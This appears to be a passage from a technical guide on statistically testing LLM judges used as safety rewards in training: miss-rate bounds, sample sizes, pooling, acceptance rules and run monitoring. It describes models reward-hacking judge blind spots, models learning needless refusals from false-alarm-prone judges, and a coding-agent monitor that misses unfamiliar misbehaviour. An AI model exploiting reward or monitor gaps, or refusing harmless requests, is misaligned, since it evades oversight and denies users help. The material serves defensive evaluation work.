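The judge in *SARSteer* missed 3 of 186 harmful responses, or 1.6%, which gives an upper bound of 4.1% on its miss rate. Mistral Small missed one of the seven violations in Reynolds's test, which gives an upper bound of 52%.

These are one-sided bounds. Many statistics programs print a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is higher because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%. For no misses in 299 cases, the upper end is 1.2% instead of 1.0%.

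A developer who wants to allow for one or two misses can plan a larger sample. Keeping the bound below 1% takes 473 harmful cases if the judge misses one and 628 if it misses two. But the developer has to fix the sample size before labelling starts. Suppose a developer labels 299 cases, finds one miss, and adds another 174 in the hope of meeting the standard for 473. A judge with a true miss rate of 1% would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, not 5%. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) studies the kind of methods whose bounds stay valid whenever the developer decides to stop, but these bounds are wider at any given sample size.

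### What a clean sample leaves open

In the earlier example of 100,000 responses, the judge passed 95,000 with confidence, and people labelled 500 of those at random. If they had found none harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share of that stratum would be 0.6%, or about 570 of the 95,000 responses.

In the other two strata, an estimated 402 borderline passes and 1,500 flagged responses were harmful, each estimate with a standard error of about 40. If the confident passes contain no harmful responses, the miss rate is 402 out of 1,902, or 21%. If they contain 570, it is 39%. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the confident passes, where people found no harmful responses. Halving the bound of 570 would take another 500 labels from that stratum, again with no harmful responses found.

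Even the figure of 570 holds only if the 500 labelled responses were chosen at random. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) distinguish this figure from what the labels establish on their own. Without an assumption about how people chose the 500, the other 94,500 responses could all be harmful.

### Kaur's audit of public test suites

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight public evaluation suites. She calculated how likely a model with a given rate of harmful output is to complete a whole suite without producing any, which she calls false certification. The table shows this probability for suites of three sizes and the number of prompts needed to bring it below 5%.

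| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%. At 0.001%, even the largest suite, with 2,100 items, would need more than 140 times as many. Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, so the audit assesses the size of the suites, not the safety of any model.

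In a test of a judge, each harmful response is a trial, and the judge fails a trial if it passes the response. If a judge catches all 520 harmful responses in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.57%. Kaur calculates the same bound for a model that produces no harm on 520 prompts.

The public AdvBench list contains 520 harmful requests, but a model that complies with 5% of them would produce only 26 harmful responses. If the judge caught all 26, its true miss rate could still be 11%. Two of the eight suites are even less useful for measuring misses, because XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

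Kaur also asks how strongly a result favours an acceptable rate over one twice as high, which is a harder standard to meet than an upper bound. Suppose a judge's true miss rate is either 0.5% or 1%. After 299 harmful cases without a miss, the evidence favours 0.5% by a factor of about 4.5. Reaching a factor of ten takes 458 cases without a miss, or 4,602 if the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%.

A single miss can count in the judge's favour by this measure. A judge with a 1% miss rate would miss about five of 520 harmful cases, so one miss favours a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by a factor of almost seven. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, one miss in 520 favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. A sample with no misses favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, which gives the developer very little evidence.

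### What raises the number

Suppose a developer tests 20 slices with 299 harmful cases each, and the judge's true miss rate is 1% in all of them. Each slice has about a 5% chance of showing no misses, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will show none by luck. If the developer then uses the judge only on slices that showed no misses, its true miss rate there will still be 1%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the 20 slices, leaving 0.25% for each. Since ln(0.0025) is exactly twice ln(0.05), each slice needs 597 harmful cases, and the total rises from 5,980 to 11,940. This correction works even when slices overlap, because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances.

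The correction for multiple tests is unnecessary if the developer will use the judge only when all 20 slices pass their tests. A judge with one bad slice then has at most a 5% chance of being approved, because the other 19 tests can only lower that chance. Those tests also make it more likely that a good judge fails. The correction is needed if the developer wants to publish 20 upper bounds and be 95% confident that all of them hold.

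**Near-duplicates.** The formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose a developer takes 30 harmful responses, rewords each one ten times, and finds that the judge catches all 300. Treating the 300 cases as independent gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the miss rate. If the judge gives the same verdict on every version of a response, only 30 cases are independent and the bound is 9.5%.

Most sets lie somewhere between these extremes. The usual adjustment is the design effect:

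design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each family of similar ones, and ρ measures how strongly the judge's errors within a family are correlated, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With ten cases per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a developer who would need 299 independent cases needs 568. With 25 cases per family and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4 and the developer needs 1,017.

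Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and shouldn't be put into the exact formula. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the miss rate varies from family to family. With the same average miss rate of 1%, that model requires about 430 cases when they come in families of ten and 625 when they come in families of 25. The rough adjustment therefore overstates the number needed here, although both methods give far more than 299.

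A judge reward makes this problem hard to avoid, because training produces several responses to every prompt. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows how easily prompts and responses get mixed up as units. According to Kaur, the company drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts with at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, with a two-sided interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response can't be calculated, because the report doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

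**Label errors.** If 1% of the responses labelled harmful are actually acceptable, a perfect judge will pass about three of 299 and appear to have a miss rate of up to 2.6%. Collecting more labels won't help, because the number of wrong ones grows in proportion. The upper bound also covers only harm that raters recognise, so it leaves out any harm that both they and the judge miss.

**Tuning the judge.** A judge also looks better than it is when tested on cases that developers used to adjust its instructions. OpenAI used cases this way to adjust its rule-based grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that tools for building judges rarely keep separate data for tuning and testing. To report no misses in 299 cases, a developer needs 299 cases that nobody used to improve the judge.

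### What lowers the number

Sampling by the judge's own score reduces the number of labels people need to find misses. This requires that people choose responses at random within each stratum and that the score separates risky responses from safe ones. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers into strata by its stated confidence, which was often wrong, and still estimated its true accuracy of 80.5% with almost no bias.

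However, the simple formula for n does not apply to a sample chosen by score. A response's score determines whether the judge passes it, so choosing responses by score affects how many misses the sample contains. The developer instead has to put a bound on each stratum of passed responses, as in the example of 95,000.

A second judge can look for harmful responses without this problem, since its scores don't determine the first judge's verdicts. But it will find only the kinds of harm it can detect. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels produced by other models, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid ones. If the two judges' misses overlap like this, the cases the first misses will be under-represented among those the second finds.

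### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference, the alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction mentioned earlier, can also reduce the number of human labels. Suppose the developer wants the share of harmful responses among the 98,000 that the judge passed. The judge can't predict this itself, because it passed them all, so a second judge supplies the predictions:

estimate = λ × (share of all 98,000 flagged by the second judge) + average of (human label − λ × second judge's verdict) over the labelled responses

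A human label of "harmful" and a flag both count as 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ, even if the second judge is biased. But the human labels must be a random sample of the same responses.

Whether this saves labels depends on the second judge and on the base rate. Suppose 500 of the 98,000 cases are harmful, and the second judge flags 60% of those and 1% of the rest. With λ = 1, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the estimate needs more than twice as many human labels as simple random sampling for the same precision, because the second judge's roughly 975 false alarms add more noise than its 300 correct flags remove.

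The best weight here is about 0.23, which saves 14% of the labels. With plenty of unlabelled responses, the largest possible saving equals the squared correlation between the second judge's verdicts and the human labels. The second judge's error rates are reasonable, but harm is so rare among these responses that the squared correlation is only 0.14. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

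Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the predicting model is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. A second judge could therefore save more than half of the labels needed to measure the first judge's accuracy only if it were more accurate than the first. A developer who had such a judge would probably use it for the reward, unless it was too expensive to run on every response.

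The reduction in human labels is often smaller in practice. In the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a test on deforestation data needed 35 human labels without predictions and 40 with predictions from a weak model. Choi and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on 56 pairs of models, with one model in each pair judging the other's answers to multiple-choice questions. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only six pairs, and for none on a second test that included images. Their calculation also left out the labels needed to find enough wrong answers to measure the judge's error rates, which would be the largest part of the labelling work when harm is rare.

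*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human labels for the kinds of case where the model predicts human ratings badly. Like Neyman allocation, this requires a pilot sample or some other early estimate.

Arawjo's software does not apply the method with fewer than 15 human labels, and for rare harm even several hundred can be too few. If people label 500 passed responses and find none harmful, the sample can be used to measure how often the second judge raises false alarms, but not how often it misses harm. The usual interval around the estimate will then be too narrow.

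### Pooling slices, and the slice that disappears

A developer with ten harmful cases in each of 20 slices can't learn much about any one slice from its cases alone. Hierarchical models get more out of such data by using all the slices to estimate each one. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends these models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each.

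A simple model for miss rates treats each slice's rate, measured in log-odds, as an average plus a deviation, with the deviations following a bell curve. The model estimates the average and the curve's width from all the slices together. It then pulls each slice's estimate towards the average, most strongly for slices with few cases. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

The method assumes that the slices resemble one another, so that a low miss rate on fraud and harassment is a reason to expect a low one on self-harm. Suppose the other slices give a starting estimate of 5% for the self-harm miss rate, with as much weight as 2 misses in 40 cases. The judge then misses 4 of 10 harmful responses about self-harm.

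| | Estimated miss rate on self-harm | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm alone | 4 / 10 = 40% | 70% |
| Pooled with the other slices | (2 + 4) / (40 + 10) = 12% | about 20% |

If the true miss rate on self-harm is 40%, the pooled bound is wrong by a factor of two. With 40 misses in 100 cases, the pooled estimate would be 30%, so pooling causes the largest errors where the developer has the least data. A full hierarchical model would pool a little less strongly because one slice is unusual, but one slice out of 20 has limited influence.

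This pull is useful in other settings. *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (2023) presents it as an advantage in experiments with digital services because it removes large differences that are probably noise. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses pooling to settle comparisons that are undecided on their own data. For a safety-critical slice, that would mean using good results on other topics to decide whether the judge can recognise harmful advice to a suicidal user.

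Luettgau and colleagues also say hierarchical models have the advantage of needing no correction for multiple comparisons. That is reasonable if the developer is worried about wrongly flagging slices as bad, since pooling makes extreme estimates rarer. Pooling protects much less against missing a slice that really is bad.

The starting assumptions, called the prior, matter too. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats 100 to 1,000 samples per group as a small-sample range in which the prior may have more influence. Few safety-critical slices contain even 100 harmful cases. With no misses in 59 cases, two common priors meant to be neutral give average miss rates of 1.6% and 0.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* responds to such conflicts by arguing that analysts should put all their real knowledge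 into the prior, because a deliberately cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when someone uses it in later calculations. That works if the knowledge is about the slice itself, but a judge's record on fraud is weak evidence of how it will perform on self-harm.

A hierarchical model can also help find problems with the judge. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses one to compare automatic graders with human ones, and shows how to add a separate term for each combination of grader and item. A similar term for each slice could reveal a judge that differs from people on only one topic, although the paper's examples use simulated data. A sensible compromise is to use pooled estimates to decide where to collect more labels, and to give every safety-critical slice an upper bound based on its own cases.

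### Synthetic and red-team cases

When natural harmful cases are too rare, developers can ask a model to write harmful responses, or hire red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. This makes a few thousand cases affordable, enough for the formulas to give a tight bound on the judge's error rate. But the bound applies only to cases made in the same way, and the model trained with the judge as its reward may produce other kinds of harmful responses.

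For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a set of 163,016 transcripts to train detectors of false statements. They made most of the transcripts synthetically because models rarely deceive people spontaneously. By comparing the labels with another model's verdicts, they estimate that 0.74% are wrong. That rate is low for training data, but among 2,995 harmful cases it would mean about 22 wrong labels, far too many to establish a miss rate below 0.1%.

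Synthetic responses also tend to be obviously harmful, because they were written to order. A model in training may produce subtler harm, such as a refusal that gives away the dangerous step or medical advice that is correct except for a lethal dose. If a developer keeps only the synthetic responses that a judge recognises as harmful, the set will contain even fewer subtle cases.

Red-team cases have a different weakness, because an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again. A hundred harmful responses from one session may therefore test the judge on only one trick. Kaur argues that when each attempt builds on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. An independent trial requires starting over with a different attacker.

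She also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the sets scored 0.18 to 0.19 for text similarity with each other but only about 0.06 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the sets could still resemble real attacks. A judge used as a reward has to score responses to whatever prompts the developer trains on, which may well include such sets. If so, the requests are representative, and the developer mainly has to check that the responses are too.

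Synthetic cases are still useful for finding weaknesses, since a single miss proves that one exists. When estimating a miss rate, the developer should count synthetic cases separately from natural ones. Suppose a judge catches all 299 synthetic harmful responses but misses 4 of 40 harmful responses that the trained model wrote. The combined miss rate is 4 in 339, or 1.2%, with an upper bound of 2.7%. On the trained model's own responses, the miss rate is 10%, with an upper bound of 21%.

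## Deciding whether the judge may be used as a reward

Before anyone labels a response, the developer writes an acceptance rule for deciding from the measured error rates whether the judge may be used as a reward. The rule lists the slices, the highest acceptable miss rate and false-alarm rate in each, the number of cases to label, and how many errors the judge may make on them. It should also fix the judge's version, instructions and flagging threshold, because changing any of these can change the error rates.

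The rule also has to cover verdicts that the training software can't read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts these failures, and how the software handles them, as part of a judge's reliability. If the software treats an unreadable verdict as a pass, the test should count an unreadable verdict on a harmful response as a miss.

### Setting the limits

One way to set a miss limit is to start from the number of harmful responses that the developer could tolerate rewarding:

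miss limit = wrong rewards tolerated in the run ÷ harmful responses the judge will score in the run

The table applies this to three slices. You can forecast the values in the second column from a short trial run. The forecast should be on the high side, because a run that goes wrong will produce more harmful responses than the trial did.

| Slice | Harmful responses expected | Wrong rewards tolerated | Miss limit | False-alarm limit |
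|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 400 | 4 | 1% | 15% |
| Self-harm | 400 | 4 | 1% | 5% |
| Shoplifting | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

The error limits are judgement calls, and research gives only a rough idea of what is safe. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, a worthless pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards before the model's use of it rose sharply. But Yue and Vance saw a model abandon a whole category of questions after a dozen wrong rejections, so a limit of 50 errors would be too high if all 50 could be of one kind.

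The highest acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how the reward treats refusals. Suppose a response earns 1 if the judge passes it, plus a bonus b if it gives a helpful answer. If the judge passes every refusal but wrongly flags a fraction f of acceptable answers, then on a harmless request a helpful answer earns 1 − f + b on average and a refusal earns 1. Training therefore favours the answer only if f is smaller than b. With a bonus of 0.2, training against a judge that flags 25% of acceptable answers about medicines would teach the model to refuse such questions. If the limit were 10%, a helpful answer would earn at least 0.1 more than a refusal on average.

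The table allows more false alarms on weapons than on self-harm because needless refusals about weapons do little damage, while turning away a person in distress can itself be harmful.

### Accepted, failed or undecided

The judge meets a limit only if the upper bound on its error rate is below the limit. For example, a judge that misses 1 of 150 harmful responses does not meet a limit of 1%, because the upper bound on its miss rate is 3.1%, even though the measured rate is 0.7%.

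An upper bound above the limit doesn't prove that the judge is bad. To show that, the developer needs a lower bound, the miss rate at which the chance of seeing at least this many misses falls to 5%. If the lower bound is also above the limit, the judge fails. Otherwise, the sample is too small to decide. With 299 harmful cases and a limit of 1%, the results divide like this:

| Misses in 299 harmful cases | Decision |
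|---|---|
| 0 | Accepted |
| 1 to 6 | Not enough evidence |
| 7 or more | Fails |

The developer shouldn't use a failed or undecided judge in the first run. A failed judge needs changes, but an undecided one may only need more labels. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions after two misses may be fixing a judge that was already good enough, and will have to test the new version from the beginning.

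### How often a good judge passes

Allowing no misses keeps the sample small, but it rejects many good judges. With 299 harmful cases, a judge whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, passes with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. With a larger sample, a judge can miss some cases and the test can still rule out a miss rate of 1%.

| Harmful cases | Misses allowed | Passes if true miss rate is 0.1% | If 0.5% | If 1% |
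|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 99.9% | 57% | 5% |
| 1,693 | 10 | over 99.9% | 77% | 5% |

Every plan in the table gives the same protection against a bad judge. The extra labels only reduce the chance that the developer rejects a good one. To accept a judge with a true miss rate of 0.5% 90% of the time, the developer needs about 2,550 harmful cases and can allow up to 17 misses. If that many harmful cases are too hard to find, it may be easier to look for a judge with a true miss rate of 0.1%, which passes even the smallest test three times out of four.

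The more slices a judge must pass, the more likely it is to fail by chance, even if its miss rate is low. If a judge misses 0.1% of cases in each of 20 slices, and each slice has a separate 299-case test that allows no misses, it will pass all 20 tests only about once in 400 attempts. With 1,049 cases and five misses allowed per slice, it will pass all 20 more than 98% of the time.

A two-stage plan can reduce the number of labels needed, provided the developer writes down both stages in advance. In the first stage, people label 368 harmful cases, and the developer accepts the judge if it misses none. If it misses any, people continue labelling until they reach 1,840 cases in total, and the developer accepts the judge if it has missed at most ten of them. Labelling can stop at the eleventh miss, since the judge can no longer pass. A judge with a 1% miss rate has at most a 2.5% chance of passing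 at each stage, so at most 5% overall. A judge with a 0.1% miss rate passes at the first stage 69% of the time, and one with a 0.5% miss rate passes at one stage or the other about 70% of the time.

The false-alarm rate is easier to test because acceptable responses are plentiful. With 500 of them, a judge can raise up to 16 false alarms and still pass the test for a 5% limit. A judge whose true false-alarm rate is 2.5% passes about 87% of the time.

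### Keeping the judge and removing a slice

Few judges will pass on every slice, so the rule should say what happens when one fails. The simplest response is to use the judge only where it passed. (This is the case in which testing many slices calls for the larger samples described earlier, because a bad slice can get through by luck.)

If the judge fails on a particular topic, the developer should remove that topic's prompts from the training run. In many cases, keeping the prompts but switching off the safety part of the reward would be worse than using the weak judge, because the model would learn only from the helpfulness score, and a detailed harmful answer can score well on helpfulness. Training on other topics may still change how the model behaves on the removed topic, so people should label some of its responses on that topic after training.

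A style of response is harder to remove, because the model being trained determines the style. Suppose a judge misses harmful material written as stories. The developer could add a rule that gives no reward to stories in reply to requests about weapons, though this would also reject some harmless fiction. But blocking one weakness can lead the model to exploit another, as happened in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

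### Sending cases to people or to another judge

Human labels can replace the judge's verdicts on a small slice of the responses. In a run of 76,800 responses, a 2% slice contains 1,536, which one person could label in about 51 hours at two minutes each. But training would have to pause at every step for about five labels. It may be more practical to collect the labels first and train on that slice separately.

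In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev judges the cases on which it is confident and passes the rest to a more expensive model. On the 3,744 items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, the two judges were almost equally accurate, at 94.7% and 94.4%. On preference questions, 12–21% of Jev's errors had confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25–41% of GPT-6's.

For a slice that has failed its test, however, Jev's confidence is a poor way to choose which cases to send to the stronger judge. The stronger judge would never receive the harmful responses that Jev confidently approves, such as those that Lee and colleagues found. The developer should first test the stronger judge on that slice, then send it every response in the slice.

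Another design lets the judge decline to answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and, if that doesn't help, leaves the case for human review. The method guarantees that the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a limit, at a chosen confidence level.

That guarantee is weak when harm is rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that confidently passes everything has an error rate of 1% and meets a limit of 5%. A developer would need a similar guarantee for harmful cases alone. The reward also has to be neutral when the judge declines to decide a case. A reward of 0 would discourage the response as if the judge had flagged it. Under GRPO, the response has no effect if it is given the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

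### Moving the threshold

If the judge returns a probability of harm, the developer can lower the threshold at which it flags a response. The judge then misses fewer harmful responses but raises more false alarms. The figures below are for a hypothetical slice of 1,000 harmful and 9,000 acceptable responses.

| Flags at a probability of | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
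|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 (4%) | 270 (3%) | |
| 0.3 | 15 (1.5%) | 810 (9%) | 22 |
| 0.1 | 5 (0.5%) | 2,700 (30%) | 189 |

The last column shows the trade-off for each change in the threshold. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, moving the threshold to 0.3 is worthwhile, but moving it to 0.1 isn't. A false-alarm rate of 30% would also outweigh the helpfulness bonus of 0.2 in the earlier example, so the model would learn to refuse.

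Using two thresholds can reduce this trade-off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that blocks a request when Jev's harm score is 0.90 or more and lets it through when the score is below 0.30. For scores in between, the model writes a response and Jev judges that as well. When a judge is used as a reward, responses with scores in the middle range could go to people or a stronger judge. Neither arrangement catches harmful responses that the judge scores very low.

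### Revising the judge and trying again

A developer can also rewrite the judge's instructions, add examples or train it further. The developer then needs to test the revised judge on new human-labeled cases, because its failures on the old ones guided the revision.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate judge will eventually pass. If a judge with a miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each test, five revisions that leave the miss rate unchanged have about a 23% chance of at least one pass. One solution is to halve the permitted chance of a false pass each time, to 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. With no misses allowed, the first test then needs 368 harmful cases and the second 437. Because each new test needs more cases, there is good reason to experiment on a separate development set and save the test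 for a version that is likely to pass.

### What a test before training can't foresee

A judge can pass all of these tests and still fail in training, because the trained model will write responses that didn't exist when the judge was tested. Testing the judge on a larger sample of the same responses doesn't solve this problem. A developer can reduce the risk by predicting some of the failures, producing others early, and watching for the rest.

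To predict which known patterns the model will exploit first, the developer can measure each pattern's exposure, which is how often the starting model produces it. Lyu and colleagues estimated exposure from 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number a full run produces. This sample was enough to find every pattern that the model later exploited first.

A pilot run can also reveal patterns that nobody listed, if it is long enough and people label the responses that the judge passed. If the range of 234 to 804 wrong rewards is a fair guide, a pattern that earns five wrong rewards per step would start spreading quickly between steps 47 and 161, and a pilot of 300 steps would catch it. A pattern that earns one wrong reward every two steps would need roughly 470 to 1,600 steps, or somewhat fewer as training makes it more common. The same pilot could easily show no problem even though a run of 2,000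 steps would go wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test that estimates how well a monitor handles unfamiliar problems. The monitor is a model that reads the work of coding agents and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The researchers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from its instructions and ran it again on cases of that category. Of the cases previously rated 3, it still rated 95% at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers at the company mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these cases. A developer can test a judge the same way by deleting one kind of harm from its content rules and counting how many harmful responses of that kind it still flags.

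### When to test again

During the full run, people should keep labelling small random samples of the responses that the judge passes. If 5% of the passed responses are harmful, a sample of 59 will contain at least one harmful response 95% of the time. Checking every ten steps of a 300-step run takes 30 samples, or 1,770 labels.

One harmful response shouldn't stop the run by itself. Even if only 0.1% of passed responses are harmful, there is an 83% chance of finding at least one in the 1,770. Finding at least two in the same sample is a better reason to stop. If the rate is 0.1%, this would happen in only about 5% of runs, whereas at a rate of 5%, each sample would have an 80% chance of containing at least two.

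| What the developer sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| One harmful response in a sample of passed responses | Label more responses of the same kind |
| Two or more in the same sample | Pause the run and test the slice again on current responses |
| The judge's rewards rise while human ratings stay flat or fall | Pause, and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| A format or phrase spreads quickly | Measure the judge's miss rate on it |
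| Refusals of harmless requests rise | Measure false alarms on the topics concerned |
| The judge, its threshold, the content rules or the prompts change | Repeat the acceptance test |

The checks have to continue after the first repair. In three of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern began to spread rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and later replaced it.

Changes to the judge are easy to overlook when another company runs it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rechecking a judge against human labels whenever the provider updates the model. If the provider offers a fixed version, using it for the whole run avoids the problem.

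### Testing the finished model through an imperfect judge

After training, the developer wants to know whether the model's harm rate is below some tolerance. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test this with a judge whose error rates are known only approximately. People label a small set of responses to estimate the judge's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. The judge then labels a much larger set.

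Let α be the tolerance. A model whose harm rate is exactly α would have this share of its responses flagged:

α′ = f + J × α

It isn't enough for the flagged share to be below α′, because it could be lower by chance, and m and f are estimates. The method therefore subtracts a margin:

threshold = α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′) / n + α² × m(1 − m) / n₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f) / n₀)

As before, n is the number of responses that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable responses that people labelled. The factor 1.645 limits the chance of approving a model at the tolerance to about 5%. With fewer human labels, the margin grows and the test becomes harder to pass.

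The judge that misses 40% of harmful responses and flags 1% of acceptable ones had its error rates measured on 100 harmful and 9,900 acceptable responses. For a tolerance of 5%, α′ is 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.05 = 3.95%. With 10,000 new responses, the margin is 0.54 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than 3.41% of them. A model with a true harm rate of 3% would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% would pass about 56% of the time. A developer who instead required the judge to flag less than 5% would approve models with true harm rates of up to 6.8%.

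The method works poorly when the tolerance is low. With a tolerance of 0.1% and the same judge and samples, the threshold for the flag rate is 0.82%. But this judge flags 1% of acceptable responses, so even a model that produced no harmful responses would pass only about one time in ten. One remedy is to have people review every flagged response, about 100 in 10,000. This removes the false alarms, so only the judge's misses need to be corrected for.

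Feng and colleagues also work out when the judge is worth using at all. If R is the model's true harm rate and the large set is big enough, the test through the judge is more likely to approve a safe model than a test on the human labels alone when

J² × R(1 − R) > α² × m(1 − m) / R + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f) / (1 − R)

With a tolerance of 5% and a true harm rate of 3%, the example judge doesn't meet this condition, so the developer would do better to use the human labels instead. A judge with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1% meets it. If that judge's false-alarm rate were 5%, the human labels would again be the better choice.

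In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the method kept wrong approvals near the intended 5%. Prediction-powered methods usually approved more of the safe models, but this method's main advantage is that it shows which of the judge's errors are responsible for a result. The simulations used a tolerance of 25%, which is far too loose for dangerous material. The proof also allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow, and the researchers warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

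As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, the human labels should be on outputs from the finished model. A different judge is also better for this test, because the finished model was trained to produce outputs that the reward judge passes.

### What evaluators have published

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most practical public tool for testing judges, which comes from RAND, an American research organisation. The software rewrites responses and checks whether the judge reacts correctly. The judge should change its verdict when a rewrite reverses the correct one, but not when it alters only the layout, wording or length. The software also repeats identical cases to see whether the verdict stays the same. People can correct or reject the rewritten cases.

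None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the judges averaged only 50% accuracy on responses rewritten to reverse the verdict. That figure is rough because the test used only ten samples per judge.

For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the software edited 16 transcripts to contain violations and 16 to be acceptable. Human reviewers had to revise 14 of the 16 meant to contain violations. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. The last column applies a 10% miss limit, which is not part of the study.

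| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable transcripts flagged | Under a 10% miss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Not enough evidence |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Not enough evidence |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 | Not enough evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Fails |

No judge could have passed, because even if a judge missed none of the 16 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 17%. The best panel of three judges made as many errors as GPT-4o alone. Dev and colleagues report pass rates and confidence intervals but don't say what result would make a judge good enough to use.

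*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* comes closer to giving a rule. It recommends that developers fix an acceptable level of agreement in advance, such as a correlation above 0.7, and advises against letting a judge make the final decision in high-stakes cases. A correlation of 0.7 would be a poor standard for a judge used as a reward, because it doesn't limit the miss rate on any slice.

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) concludes that the judge it tested is a strong baseline but not ready for deployment, partly because the judge could be fooled on at least one regulatory principle. It recommends reporting how often a judge is fooled on each principle alongside overall accuracy. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes uses, recommends a judge from a different model family that is at least as capable as the model it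 scores, but says neither condition is enforceable. It lets each deploying team set its own threshold for agreement among human reviewers but does not require one.

Official guidance is similarly general. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices, and asked for comments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to check the grader for bias and to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, but such a sample will contain few rare harms. The guidance mainly concerns capability tests and excludes the interpretation of results.

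### What laboratories have published

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) confirms that the company uses a judge reward for safety. A language model rates the severity of undesirable behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and the training software lowers the reward accordingly. Sometimes this penalty applies across several training environments at once, which makes separate error rates for each environment especially useful. The card gives no comparison of the judge with human labels, no error rates and no standard that the judge had to meet.

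OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from language-model graders for 13 categories of harm. On difficult conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of responses without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% after an update. A small grading error couldn't explain a change that large, but the addendum doesn't give the graders' error rates, so a reader can't tell how many of the remaining failures are real or how many failures the graders missed.

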